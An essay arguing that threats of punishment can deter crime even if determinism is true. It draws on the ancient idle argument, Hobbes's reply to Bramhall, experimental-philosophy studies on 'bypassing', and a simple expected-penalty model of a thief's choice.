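# Does deterrence work under determinism? The argument that punishment cannot reduce crime if every act is fixed in advance

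## What do determinism and deterrence mean?

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Deterrence is the prevention of crime through the threat of punishment. Some people think that deterrence cannot work if determinism is true. They argue that if the state of the world a thousand years ago settled that a man would break into a house last Tuesday, then he was always going to do it, and the law against burglary made no difference. Whether this argument succeeds depends a good deal on what the words mean, because several ideas that people mistake for determinism would be a much bigger problem for the criminal law than determinism is.

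### Determinism and its neighbours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives determinism two requirements. The world must have a definite state at any given time, and there must be laws of nature that hold everywhere and always. The world is deterministic if a full description of its state at one time, together with a full statement of the laws, logically entails its state at every later time, so that only one future is possible given that past and those laws.

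The state in question is the state of the whole world. Suppose a woman notices a bright blue star at night and decides to stay outside a little longer. A month earlier, the light she saw was still outside the solar system, so even a perfect description of the solar system at that time would not have fixed her decision. The causes people usually give for a crime are also incomplete. A man may be poor, drunk and in bad company and still not break a window, because his phone rings or a neighbour's light comes on. Determinism is the claim that everything together settles what a person does, not that upbringing, genes or neighbourhood settle it alone. "Everything" includes the criminal law, the patrol car round the corner and whatever the man believes about both.

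Fatalism is the thesis that what happens will happen whatever anyone decides or does. In the Greek legend, Oedipus learns that he will kill his father, stays away from home to avoid this, and kills him on the road. No decision of his would have changed the outcome. Ordinary causes don't work this way, even in a deterministic world. A kettle boils because somebody switched it on, and it would have stayed cold if nobody had.

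Philosophers today usually use "fatalism" to mean that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, mentions another use, the acceptance of determinism along with the loss of human freedom. He finds the version in which things happen "whatever we think or do" barely coherent on the face of it, but that version matters for punishment. If it were true of burglary, the burglar would break in whether he feared prison or not.

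A little notation makes the gap between the two theses easier to see. Let P₀ stand for the complete state of the world at some past moment, L for the laws of nature, P for some later fact such as a burglary, and □ for "necessarily". Determinism gives

□((P₀ & L) → P)

which reads: necessarily, if the past was like that and the laws are like that, the burglary happens. It does not give □P, that the burglary had to happen come what may. With a different past, say one in which the town had hired more police, the burglary might not have followed.

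Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis describe the confusion in similar terms in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*. They also measured how common it is. In one of their two studies, people read about a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything, including a man called John's decision to have French fries. They then rated claims, such as that John would have ended up with the fries no matter what he tried to do. Across both studies, 475 of 585 participants (81%) misunderstood determinism. Some took it for fatalism, and some thought it meant that a person's wants and beliefs have no effect on what they do. Others made the opposite mistake, thinking that John could have chosen differently with everything up to that moment exactly the same.

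The marking was strict, which pushes the figure up. Inarimori, Haruki and Miyazono report in *Folk Intuitions about Free Will and Moral Responsibility* that 98% of those tested on the fries story agreed with at least one statement implying that wants and beliefs have no effect on what people do, though the figure is still 91% by average agreement. One of those statements was that it is not "up to John" whether he eats the fries, which a philosopher who understands determinism might accept. The true rate of confusion is therefore probably lower than 81%, but it is not low.

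Inarimori and colleagues explain that a person's own state of mind can be the direct cause of an act, even if factors beyond the person's control ultimately determine it. Philosophers on both sides of the free-will debate accept this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003). If a woman raises her hand because she chose to, then, other things being equal, she would not have raised it without that choice. The ancient idle argument, that there is no point in calling a doctor if fate has already settled whether you will recover, rests on a mistaken inference from "fixed" to "fixed whatever we do".

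People also confuse determinism with predictability, partly because of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1820 he pictured an intelligence that knew every force and every position in nature at one instant and could work out the whole future from them. Later mathematics showed that no intelligence inside a world like ours could do this. Forecasts can fail even for small systems. On a frictionless billiard table with a round obstacle, two shots at almost the same angle stay close together until they start to hit the obstacle. After several such bounces they are in quite different places, though strict laws fix both paths completely.

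A burglary may have been settled long ago and still be impossible for anyone to predict. Conversely, a city's yearly total of burglaries may be easy to forecast even if pure chance plays a part in each one. So nobody could list in advance the people who "were always going to offend". Neither the legislature that passes a law nor the thief who thinks it over knows how things will turn out.

The last related doctrine is logical determinism, the thesis that every statement about the future is already true or false. Aristotle's example was a sea battle. If one person says that there will be a battle tomorrow and another denies it, it seems that one of them must be right today, and that nobody can then change what will happen. The same puzzle arises for crime. If it is true on Monday that a man will rob a bank on Friday, the threat of prison seems unable to stop him.

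Logical determinism does not show that punishment cannot deter. Carneades, a Greek philosopher of the second century BCE, saw that the truth of a prediction does not bring about the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains that, in his view, a prediction is true simply because things turn out that way. Suppose someone predicts on Monday that a man will commit a robbery on Wednesday. If he does, he causes the robbery, through his wants and beliefs. If the thought of prison puts him off, the prediction was false all along, so deterring him did not require anyone to change a truth.

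Carneades was less relaxed about causes. He thought that our actions would not be in our power if an unbroken chain of natural causes fixed them. He was right at least to treat this as separate from logical determinism, because determinism is a thesis about the laws, while logical determinism could hold even in a world of pure chance, where no law fixes anything.

### Free will, and why the truth of determinism can wait

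The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives two reasons why determinism seems to threaten free will. If the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future, it seems that nobody can do otherwise than they do. And if conditions sufficient for an act existed before the agent was born, the agent does not seem to be its ultimate source.

Incompatibilism is the view that determinism, if true, rules out free will. Compatibilism is the view that people can have free will and responsibility even if determinism is true. Classical compatibilists such as Thomas Hobbes held that freedom is roughly the ability to do what one wants without obstacles, an ability people can often have even if their actions are determined. Libertarians about free will (unrelated to the political movement) are incompatibilists who think people have free will and determinism is therefore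 false.

Free-will sceptics hold that nobody has the kind of free will that would make punishment deserved. Some argue for this from determinism. Others, such as the philosopher Galen Strawson, think such freedom is impossible whether or not determinism is true. Strawson (2011), in *Free will*, concludes that nothing can be truly morally responsible, but grants that the feeling of absolute responsibility persists despite every argument against it.

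Nobody has settled whether determinism is true. Many physicists came to reject it because of quantum mechanics, the physics of the very small, but quantum mechanics also has a deterministic version, which goes back to the physicist David Bohm. The question about deterrence is whether threats work if determinism is true, and answering it doesn't require knowing whether determinism is true.

A small failure of determinism would not remove the question either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a world in which particles pop into existence from nothing, but only once in a thousand years. Determinism would be strictly false there, but anyone who worried that burglars were always going to burgle would have just as much reason to worry.

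### What punishment can do to crime

Modern deterrence theory dates from the eighteenth century. Forrester and Ruiz, in *Classical Theories of Criminology*, trace it to the Italian writer Cesare Beccaria, who published *On Crimes and Punishments* in 1764, and the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that people seek pleasure and avoid pain, and that lawmakers can use this. Thinkers of their time championed free will over the older idea that human behaviour is predestined, which may help explain why deterrence and free will so often seem to depend on each other.

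Punishment may reduce crime in several ways, and a prison sentence, such as two years for burglary, can involve all of them at once.

- Other people know that burglars go to prison, and some of them decide against burglary. This is general deterrence, the prevention of crime in the population at large through the threat of punishment.
- The burglar comes out, remembers what prison was like and stays honest for fear of going back. This is specific deterrence.
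- During the two years he cannot burgle any houses, whatever he may want. This is incapacitation, which prevents crime by physically removing the chance to offend.
- He may learn a trade in prison, or get off drugs, and have less reason to steal afterwards. This is rehabilitation.

Only general and specific deterrence work through fear of punishment. Locking a man in a cell prevents him from committing burglaries even if he has never thought about the law. A fall in crime after a wave of imprisonment therefore does not by itself show that the threat of prison frightened anybody. The claim that "punishment cannot reduce crime if every act is fixed" is also too broad. Hardly anyone would deny that confinement can prevent crime even if every act is fixed, so the serious dispute is about threats.

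Desert is what a person merits for an act, whether or not any good comes of their receiving it. Someone who thinks a burglar deserves two years in prison will think so even if the sentence prevents no further burglary. Free-will sceptics deny that he deserves the sentence, but he and other people might still fear it.

### Certainty, severity and swiftness

In classical deterrence theory, three features of a punishment affect how well it deters. Certainty is the likelihood of being caught and punished, severity is how harsh the punishment is, and swiftness, or celerity, is how soon it follows the offence. Forrester and Ruiz illustrate certainty with a small town that responds to graffiti by adding police patrols and cameras, which raises the chance of punishment without changing the penalty. Their example of swiftness is the speeding fine, which in Australia usually reaches the driver within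 weeks.

Certainty and severity combine in the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance, as the person sees it, of suffering it. Suppose that the fine for dumping rubbish by the roadside is £500, and that a man thinks he has a 1 in 50 chance of having to pay it. His expected penalty is

£500 × 1/50 = £10.

If the proper tip charges £15, dumping looks cheaper. The council could double the fine to £1,000 or double his chance of getting caught to 1 in 25. Either change raises the expected penalty to £20, which makes the tip the cheaper choice.

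On paper the two changes have the same effect, but real offenders may respond to them differently. Forrester and Ruiz cite research in which certainty matters more than severity. The expected penalty also depends on the risk as the person sees it, so if the council doubles its patrols and the man never notices, his expected penalty is still £10 and he goes on dumping. The calculation leaves out swiftness, though a fine next week may well deter him more than a fine in two years' time. Few people do this arithmetic, so the expected penalty is a simplified picture of how someone with a rough sense of the risk takes it into account.

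Arguments about punishment tend to mix up three questions. One is whether a threat can affect what people do if determinism is true. This is mainly a philosophical question about how threats, choices and causes are related.

Another question is whether the punishments that courts actually impose reduce crime. Answering it takes evidence, and the answer could be no even if threats can deter people in a deterministic world, because a penalty can't deter people who haven't heard of it.

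Whether punishment deters crime is a separate question from whether it is just. If a court jails an innocent man whom everybody believes to be guilty, the sentence may deter other people as much as a sound conviction would, but it is still unjust. A free-will sceptic can accept that threats work and that prison prevents burglaries, and still object to prison.

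## Why would anyone think punishment is useless if every act is fixed?

People argue in at least three ways that determinism makes punishment useless, and a reply that refutes one argument may not refute another. Suppose determinism is true, a man called Tom is standing outside a jeweller's shop, and the law threatens thieves with prison.

In version (a), Tom will do what he is going to do whatever the penalty:

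1. It is already fixed whether Tom will steal.
2. If it is fixed that he will steal, he will steal whether or not the law threatens him.
3. If it is fixed that he will not steal, he will walk past whether or not the law threatens him.
4. So the threat makes no difference to what Tom does.

In version (b), nobody can change a fixed future:

1. It is already fixed how many thefts there will be next year.
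2. Nobody can change what is already fixed.
3. To reduce theft is to change the number of thefts that are going to happen.
4. So nobody can reduce theft, by punishment or by any other means.

In version (c), the remote past leaves the threat with nothing to do:

1. The state of the world a thousand years ago, together with the laws of nature, was enough to settle that Tom would steal.
2. The threat of prison came into existence long after that.
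3. If something was already enough to settle an act, nothing later can add to it.
4. So the threat adds nothing.

Version (a) is about one man at a time, but it generalises easily. If the threat makes no difference to whether Tom or anybody else steals, it makes no difference to the amount of theft.

### The sick man and the doctor

Version (a) began as an argument about illness more than two thousand years ago. Cicero reports it in his dialogue *De Fato* ("On Fate", 44 BCE, translated into English by Harris Rackham in 1942), roughly as follows. A sick man is fated either to recover or not to recover. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor. If he is fated not to recover, he won't, whether or not he calls one. So there is no point in calling a doctor. Version (a) is the same argument with a thief in place of the patient and the threat of punishment in place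 of the doctor.

Greek philosophers called this the *argos logos*, the idle argument, because anyone who followed it would spend their life doing nothing. Cicero adds that the argument can be made without the word "fate", by starting from the claim that the statement "you will recover" has been true from all eternity. A modern reader who doesn't believe in fate may therefore still be using the idle argument, since it only requires that something has settled the outcome, whether that is destiny or physics.

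The best-known ancient reply came from Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BCE. The Stoics believed that everything happens by fate, so he could not deny that every act is fixed. He distinguished two kinds of fated event. Some are simple. For example, if Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die that day whatever he does. Others are complex. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, it makes no sense to add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because his sleeping with a woman is fated too. Likewise, if someone predicts that the wrestler Milo will wrestle at Olympia, it would be silly to reply that he will wrestle with or without an opponent.

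Chrysippus called such events *confatalia*, now usually translated as "co-fated". He said that calling the doctor is as much fated as recovering. Likewise, if it is fixed that a woman will walk past a jeweller's without stealing anything, it may also be fixed that she will think of prison just beforehand.

Chrysippus's reply blocks the idle argument, but his examples make it look stronger than it is. Wrestling requires an opponent by definition, whereas many people recover without a doctor. It could be fated that a man calls a doctor and recovers even though the doctor does nothing to help him, as must often have happened in the third century BCE. So Chrysippus refutes one bad argument that doctors are useless, but he doesn't show that they help. That depends on whether their treatments work. Likewise, whether prison deters theft depends on how would-be thieves respond to the threat of it,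 and the fact that both the threat and the honest behaviour were fixed in advance doesn't settle this.

His simple events also raise a difficulty. If some events, like the death of Socrates, were fixed whatever anyone did, fatalism would be true of them, and we would have to ask whether burglaries were among them. But determinism gives no reason to believe that there are any such events. Human effort can't affect tomorrow's sunrise, but that is because the sun is so far away and so heavy. Burglary is different because it depends on burglars wanting to do it.

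### Bramhall's charges and Hobbes's sword

John Bramhall, an Anglican bishop, explicitly extended the argument to punishment in the 1640s, in a dispute with Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes believed that every act has causes that make it necessary, and Bramhall did not. Bramhall listed what would follow if Hobbes were right. Laws that prohibit any action would be unjust. All deliberation and advice would be in vain, and warning a sensible adult would be no more use than warning a child or a madman. Praise, blame, reward and punishment would also be in vain, as would books, weapons, tutors and medicines. The point about medicines resembles the ancient example of the patient and his doctor.

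This list mixes two different complaints, that punishment would be unjust and that it would be pointless. The ancient opponents of fate whom Cicero describes made only the first. They argued that if fate controls our desires, and our desires control our actions, then nothing we do is in our power, and so all praise, blame, honours and punishments are unfair. Hobbes answered both of Bramhall's complaints, but only his answer to the charge of pointlessness matters for deterrence.

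Bramhall expected the defence that people don't know how things will turn out and so have reason to take precautions anyway. He objected in advance that ignorance of the outcome is not a good enough motive for taking them. Hobbes agreed, and said that defence was not the answer he had in mind.

Hobbes answered that consultation is not in vain, because it causes a man to choose one thing rather than another. He thought Bramhall was wrong to reason that if I must do this rather than that, I shall do it even if I don't deliberate at all. Hobbes compared this to saying that if I am going to be alive tomorrow, I shall be alive then "though I run myself through with a sword to-day."

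The comparison works because its mistake is easy to see. Suppose that a man will in fact be alive tomorrow. Then it is also a fact that he won't run himself through with a sword today. He survives because he leaves the sword alone, so it would be mad to treat his survival as guaranteed and the sword as harmless. Hobbes made the same point about the tutors and the medicines, replying that even an effect that must happen happens only through its causes. He went further about punishment, arguing that the law is itself one of the causes of honesty.

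Hobbes seems to have thought the argument itself was safe but worried about how the public would take it. He conceded that, given how people are, discussing the question would hurt their piety more than help it, and he asked that his answer be kept private.

### From "he will" to "he would have anyway"

Version (a) fails because the phrase "whether or not" in steps 2 and 3 has both a weak sense and a strong one. Step 2 is true only in the weak sense, but the conclusion needs the strong one.

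Let S stand for "Tom steals" and T for "the law threatens Tom". Logicians use a weak kind of "if", written →, on which "T → S" is true whenever S is true, no matter what T is about. S by itself therefore guarantees both T → S and ¬T → S, where ¬ means "not". So if Tom is going to steal, then in this sense he steals if the law threatens him and he steals if it doesn't. Likewise, if a kettle is going to boil, then it boils if somebody switches it on and it boils if nobody does, but this is not a reason to leave it off.

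The claim that the threat makes no difference is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had something been different. It amounts to this: if the law had not threatened Tom, he would still have stolen. Determinism doesn't imply anything of the kind. In the notation used earlier, with P₀ for the state of the world at some past moment and L for the laws of nature, what it gives is

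□((P₀ & L) → S).

But the threat has a history too. Parliament passed the law for reasons, and those reasons had causes, so we also have

□((P₀ & L) → T).

Now suppose nobody threatens thieves, so T is false. Then P₀ and L cannot both be as they actually are. The guarantee that Tom steals depended on both, so it no longer holds. Determinism alone implies neither that Tom steals in this case nor that he doesn't, and to find out we would need to know something about Tom.

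Tom might have stolen even without the threat of punishment and still steal with it, perhaps because he is desperate for money, has never heard of the law, or thinks he can't be caught. The threat would then make no difference to him, but that would be because of his situation, and he could be just as hard to deter if determinism were false.

Version (a) also tends to focus on people who were always going to offend, and they are by definition people whom the threat did not stop. If threats work, their successes are among the people who didn't offend. Suppose that Ann stood outside the same shop, thought about prison and walked on. She was always going to walk on, but it may also have been fixed that she would do so *because* she thought about prison. In that case the threat prevented a theft, and step 3 is false of her, since it implies that she would have walked on regardless.

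### What "reducing crime" compares

The mistake in version (b) is harder to find, because its first two steps are true if determinism is true. If the number of thefts next year is fixed, nobody will make it different from what it will be. The mistake is in the meaning of "reducing" in step 3.

Suppose a town had 400 burglaries last year, brought in a tougher penalty, and had 300 this year. If determinism is true, this year's figure was always going to be 300, and nobody replaced a future containing 400 burglaries with one containing 300. Crime has still fallen, because 300 is less than 400. A series of numbers can go down even if each one is fixed in advance, as the height of the tide at a harbour does twice a day.

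A fall over time is not yet a reduction *by the penalty*, however. For that, the comparison has to be with what would have happened otherwise:

reduction = (burglaries there would have been without the penalty) − (burglaries there are).

Suppose burglaries fall from 400 to 300 in the year after a penalty is introduced. If there would have been 380 without the penalty, because a new factory was already giving local burglars jobs, then the penalty prevented 80 burglaries. A penalty can also reduce crime while crime is rising. If burglaries had risen from 400 to 450 but would otherwise have risen to 500, the penalty would have prevented 50. In each case, the actual number was always going to occur, and the number without the penalty is counterfactual. A penalty reduces crime if the actual number is lower than the counterfactual one, which doesn't require any fixed fact to change.

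People talk about what would have happened even with machines, where determinism seems most plausible. When a fuse blows and the house doesn't burn down, everyone agrees that the fuse prevented a fire. Nobody supposes that it altered a future in which the house was already burning, and an electrician could work out from the wiring and the current what would have happened without it. This counts against the objection someone might raise that, if determinism is true, only one thing could ever have happened, so talk of what "would have" happened is empty. Estimating how many burglaries there would have been under a different penalty is much harder, since it takes evidence from places or times where the penalty was different, but the difficulty is practical.

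Version (b) would imply that nobody has ever reduced anything, even in a world of pure chance. On that version, reducing crime would require making next year's number of thefts different from what it will be. Nobody can do that, with or without determinism, just as nobody can make last year's number different from what it was.

### The version that remains

These replies leave version (c) mostly untouched. Its defenders can admit that Tom might have acted differently without the threat, and that lowering the crime rate doesn't mean changing the future. They still think that the distant past did all the causing, and that the threat, like everything else since, was just an event in between.

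Carneades came close to this position, since he thought that an unbroken chain of causes would leave nothing in our power. Cicero reports that Carneades found the idle argument and the replies to it careless, and argued from the chain of causes instead. Carneades was sure that something is in our power, so he concluded that not everything happens by fate. Someone equally sure of determinism can reverse the reasoning and conclude that human threats and decisions contribute nothing.

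The step to examine is step 3, the claim that if an earlier state was enough to settle an act, nothing later can add to it. Judging this claim requires an account of what makes one event a cause of another, rather than just an earlier event. Pointing out that "fixed" doesn't mean "fixed whatever we do" isn't enough.

### Zeno and the thieving slave

The most famous reply to the criminal who blames fate is a joke that Diogenes Laertius tells in *Life of Zenon* about Zeno of Citium, the founder of the Stoic school. Zeno was whipping a slave he had caught stealing. The slave protested that it was fated that he should steal. "Yes," said Zeno, "and that you should be beaten."

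Zeno's reply is a good one, and it shows that the slave's excuse covers everybody. If fate excuses the slave for stealing, it also excuses Zeno for whipping him. The slave can't consistently treat himself as a helpless product of the past and Zeno as somebody who could stop.

It doesn't show that whipping works. Zeno could have said exactly the same if he had been whipping the slave because it was raining. "It was fated" is true of every event if it is true of any, so it can't recommend one course of action over another. To know whether the beating was any use, one would have to know whether the slave stole less afterwards, or whether the other slaves in the house heard about it and left the silver alone. The story doesn't include either. (The slave, for his part, had not claimed that the beating was useless. His plea was that he couldn't help it, which is a plea about desert.)

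Bramhall seems to have brought the story into his dispute with Hobbes as an argument against necessity. He called it the *argumentum baculinum*, the argument from the stick. Hobbes replied that, if anything, the story supported necessity, since the man who believed in it gave the beating and the man who mocked it was beaten. That is a fair debating point, but who beat whom is not evidence for or against necessity.

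The joke does rule out the view, common in arguments about punishment, that criminals are determined and judges are free. In a deterministic world, the acts of the judge who passes the sentence, the voters who wanted it and the reformer who protests are as fixed as the thief's.

### Does the argument defeat itself?

This suggests a quick reply to anyone who uses version (a) to argue for abolishing punishment. A reformer might write a pamphlet arguing that Parliament should repeal threats of punishment because every act is fixed and threats are therefore useless. By the same reasoning, whether Parliament will repeal them is already fixed, so the result will be the same whether or not anyone writes a pamphlet, and writing one is pointless. Cicero saw that the idle argument, if sound, would abolish all action from life, and giving advice is an action.

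This doesn't prove that the argument is unsound. A consistent fatalist could say that threats are useless, that saying so is useless too, and that he was always going to say so. He would not be contradicting himself, because a claim can be true even if there is no point in making it.

The objection does stop people from using the argument selectively. Hardly anyone who thinks determinism makes prison pointless also thinks it makes locks, alarms, drug treatment and pamphlets pointless. Yet version (a) isn't specific to prison. If it applies to a two-year sentence, it also applies to a locked door, since the thief who was always going to get in will get in. A reformer who still wants to say that prison in particular fails needs another reason, such as evidence that thieves don't think about prison. That claim is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on determinism.

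The pamphlet is more useful as an example than as a refutation. Most reformers, even determinists, expect to persuade some members of Parliament. They suppose that a politician who reads a good reason for repeal may vote for repeal as a result, and that the pamphlet was always going to be one of the causes of that vote. Advice and threats both work, when they do, by giving somebody a reason. If advice can affect a politician whose acts are determined, it is hard to see why a threat could never affect a thief whose acts are determined too.

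### Why the mistake is tempting

The flaw in the idle argument has been known since antiquity, yet intelligent people keep making the argument. Experimental philosophers, who study philosophical ideas by surveying ordinary people, offer one explanation. They think people misread determinism as meaning that wants and beliefs have no effect on what anyone does, a mistake that turned up in the French-fries study. Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray call this "bypassing", because the causes of an act seem to go round the person's mind. If determinism did work this way, threatening a thief with prison would be useless, because his fear of prison would have no effect on whether he stole.

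Nahmias and Murray (2011), in *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will*, had people read one of four descriptions of a deterministic universe. In one, the universe repeatedly restarts from exactly the same conditions with the same laws, and each time a woman called Jill decides to steal a necklace at a certain moment and then steals it. Another described the universe of John's French fries, with a murderer added. The other two were abstract, with no questions about a particular person.

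Everyone then rated seven statements on a six-point scale. Three were about whether people in that universe could have free will, be fully morally responsible and deserve blame. The other four tested for bypassing, for example with the idea that Jill's decision to steal makes no difference to what she does. Anyone who averaged above 3.5 on these four counted as confusing determinism with bypassing.

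People who thought that Jill's decisions had no effect also tended to deny that she was free or responsible. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*, a survey of the field by Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono (2024), reports that the two sets of answers were negatively correlated, at about −0.73 among roughly 250 people. Bypassing answers and denials of freedom were both more common in response to the abstract descriptions. Nahmias and Murray concluded that most people who seem to find determinism incompatible with free will are reacting to the idea of a world in which minds don't matter, rather than to determinism itself.

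A correlation doesn't show which way the influence runs. In *The Lesson of Bypassing*, Rose and Nichols suggested that people instead first decide there is no free will in such a universe, and then express this by agreeing that decisions have no effect. They compared statistically how well causal diagrams of the two possibilities fitted the same data. The diagram with the denial of free will first fitted well, and the one with bypassing first fitted badly. But they had only 60 usable participants, which is not many for choosing between causal diagrams.

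Rose and Nichols's next study is more relevant to deterrence. They had noticed that people don't make the bypassing mistake about volcanoes or computers. They described a deterministic universe to 95 people and gave each person one of three examples: John deciding to have fries, John adding 39 and 6 in his head, or an earthquake knocking over a tree. They then asked whether the relevant cause had any effect, and whether the relevant kind of event happened in that universe at all.

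| Example | Average agreement that the cause has no effect (1 to 7) | Share who denied that such events happen |
|---|---|---|
| Making a decision | 4.75 | 47% |
| Adding numbers | 3.50 | 12% |
| Trees falling over | 2.00 | 0% |

Nearly half thought that nobody in a deterministic universe makes decisions. Rose and Nichols think this is why people conclude that decisions in such a universe have no effects. For many people, a decision is by definition something that earlier events don't settle, so a deterministic universe contains no decisions that could affect anything.

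An intervention tests the direction of causation better than any diagram, and Murray and Nahmias (2012) ran one in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*. They added a note to the descriptions saying that determinism doesn't mean bypassing. Bypassing answers fell and attributions of freedom and responsibility rose, as one would expect if the confusion was causing the judgements. With the French-fries description, though, Rose and Nichols point out that the note only reduced bypassing answers from 66% to 49%. Either that description is very misleading or people don't easily give up the idea that determinism means bypassing.

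There is reason to blame the description. In *Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension?*, Cova and Martinez (2024) used a much longer one. It states that a man would have acted differently if his beliefs or desires had been different, and that he has his fries because of his state of mind. Participants then read about Jeremy, who lives in the universe it describes and robs a bank. Only 15% gave bypassing answers on the Nahmias and Murray questions. On a stricter set of questions about the same robbery, 38% answered wrongly, compared with 82% of a similar group who had read the standard description. Participants may partly have been repeating what the text had told them, but they could evidently accept both that Jeremy's act was certain given the past and that his mind produced it.

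Cova and Martinez also criticized the evidence behind some of the more alarming figures. Nadelhoffer and colleagues had recruited their participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. When Cova and Martinez did the same, 55% of their participants agreed that a bank robber deserved praise, and 88% agreed that he deserved blame. Many were apparently clicking the right-hand side of the scale just to finish. Participants from a more reliable website gave much more sensible answers to most questions. With the standard description, however, between 80% and 90% of them still answered the strict bypassing questions incorrectly, so careless clicking can't be the whole explanation.

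The wording of the questions may have affected the answers. People responded quite differently to the four statements meant to detect fatalism. Even after the long description, only 34% disagreed that Jeremy would have acted as he did "no matter what he tried to do", but 70% disagreed that his act had to happen even if the past had been different. It is hard to believe both that the act depended on the past and that nothing Jeremy tried would have mattered. Many people probably take "no matter what" to mean "for certain". If so, ordinary English partly blurs the difference between "he will" and "he would have anyway", and a person can accept step 2 of version (a) without noticing which of the two they have agreed to.

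Other results are mixed. Inarimori and colleagues gave 999 Japanese adults a story about a man who poisons his wife's tea, and found that bypassing still affected their judgements of freedom and responsibility after controlling for how much they wanted him punished. In five studies, Feltz and Millan (2015), *An error theory for compatibilist intuitions*, found that people generally distinguish determinism from fatalism, though many were willing to call even a fated murderer free.

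Some participants in studies of determinism seem to deny that a person in a deterministic universe could crave an ice cream, resist the craving and not buy one. *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, a 2025 post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, argues that researchers should stop treating such answers as the result of badly designed studies. It takes them at face value, as "a very extreme incompatibilist view" on which determinism rules out ordinary self-control. Sam Murray, one of the researchers who had measured such answers as misunderstandings, replied in the comments that people's answers about determinism are inconsistent with one another, which makes it doubtful that they express any settled view.

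The questions described here were about freedom, blame and control, and none was about whether a threat would work. The connection with deterrence is therefore an inference, but the ice cream example makes it a direct one. Someone who is deterred from stealing a necklace wants it but doesn't take it, because of what might happen. Anyone who thinks that people whose acts are determined can't resist a craving will think that they can't be deterred either.

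Even if we reserve the word "decision" for choices that nothing settles in advance, it wouldn't follow that people in a deterministic universe can't be deterred. Almost nine in ten of Rose and Nichols's participants agreed that people in such a universe can add 39 and 6, and on average they rejected the idea that the numbers have no effect on the answer. Comparing the expected penalty for dumping rubbish with the fee at a legal tip is the same kind of calculation, and the answer can change if the fine goes up. Someone who can do this calculation can take the threat of punishment into account, whether or not we call the result a decision.

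## How does a threat work on someone whose choice is determined?

Suppose Carl always compares what he would gain from a theft with the penalty he expects, and steals whenever the gain is larger. In a hardware shop, he sees a drill he could sell for £50. The fine for shoplifting is £200. He thinks there is a 10% chance that the shop will catch him, so his expected penalty is £20, and he steals the drill. If he had thought the chance was 30%, his expected penalty would have been £60 and he would have left the drill.

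Suppose Carl steals a drill from a shop whenever his gain is greater than the fine multiplied by what he thinks is his chance of getting caught. If he gains £50 and the fine is £200, he steals the drill whenever he puts that chance below 25%. He therefore steals it at 10% but not at 30%. The rule determines his choice in both cases, but the size of the threat still affects what he does. A spreadsheet using the same rule would also give different answers for 10% and 30%, although it has no freedom at all.

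The sum is crude, partly because it assumes that Carl keeps the drill even if the shop catches him. If he has to give it back, he compares £45 (a 90% chance of £50) with £20 when the chance of being caught is 10%, and £35 with £60 when it is 30%. He makes the same two choices as before, but his tipping point falls from 25% to 20%.

### From the statute book to the shelf

Several things have to happen before the law can affect Carl.

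1. Parliament sets a fine of £200, and the shop hires a guard who catches thieves.
2. Carl sees the guard stop somebody at the door, and comes to think that the chance of getting caught is 30%.
3. While he is looking at the drill he remembers the guard, and sets the fine against the £50.
4. The fine weighs more.
5. He leaves without the drill.

Each of these events can have causes that made it certain. Parliament acted because shopkeepers complained. Carl saw the guard at work because he happened to need screws that morning. The fine weighs heavily with him because his rent is due. Philosophers call steps 3 and 4 deliberation, which means weighing reasons for and against the options a person thinks they have, then deciding. This definition allows both the reasons and the weight a person gives them to have prior causes.

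If any one step fails, Carl steals the drill. If there is no guard, or Carl has never noticed him, he still thinks his chance of being caught is 10%. If he has noticed the guard but is too drunk to think of him, his belief doesn't affect his choice. If the drill is worth £70 to him, he remembers the guard, does the sum and steals it anyway. The last step can fail too, since some people see that a theft isn't worth it and still commit it.

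The first step matters mainly because it produces the second. If Carl mistakes the shop's dummy camera for a real one, it deters him as well as a real one would. Chrysippus could say only that calling the doctor and recovering might be fated together, whereas the five steps also describe how one event helps to bring about another.

The same rule gives a crime rate when many people follow it. Suppose five people in the shop would gain £10, £30, £50, £70 and £90 from stealing something. If they all put the chance of getting caught at 10%, their expected penalty is £20 and four of them steal. At 30% it is £60 and only two do. A rise from 10% to 14% would change nothing, because the expected penalty would be £28 and the same four would still gain more than that. The figures determine every choice, but thefts still halve when the perceived risk rises from 10% to 30%.

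### The past works through the present

The five steps also bear on the argument that a threat can change nothing because the distant past has already fixed every act. The physicist Arthur Eddington put forward a version of this argument, asking what significance there could be in his struggle to give up smoking if the laws of physics had already determined that a lit pipe would be in his mouth the next day. The American philosopher Dickinson Miller, writing as R. E. Hobart, replied in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* (1934) that the laws determine this only if Eddington gives up the struggle. If determinism is true, he wrote, tomorrow is fixed "through my struggle".

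Hobart added that the past cannot determine an event except through the present. The state of the world a thousand years ago settled that Carl would leave the drill only because it also settled that there would be a guard, that Carl would see him, and that Carl would care about £200. The past settled the colour of Carl's coat too, and Hobart's point alone doesn't show that the guard mattered and the colour didn't. Showing that requires an account of what separates a cause from something that merely happens along the way.

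Hobart also warned against thinking of a reason as one billiard ball hitting another. If the guard tackles Carl at the door, Carl stops regardless of what he wants. The threat of a fine gives him information, and it stops him only because he would rather keep £200 than have the drill. In Hobart's terms, he is caused but not compelled to leave the drill.

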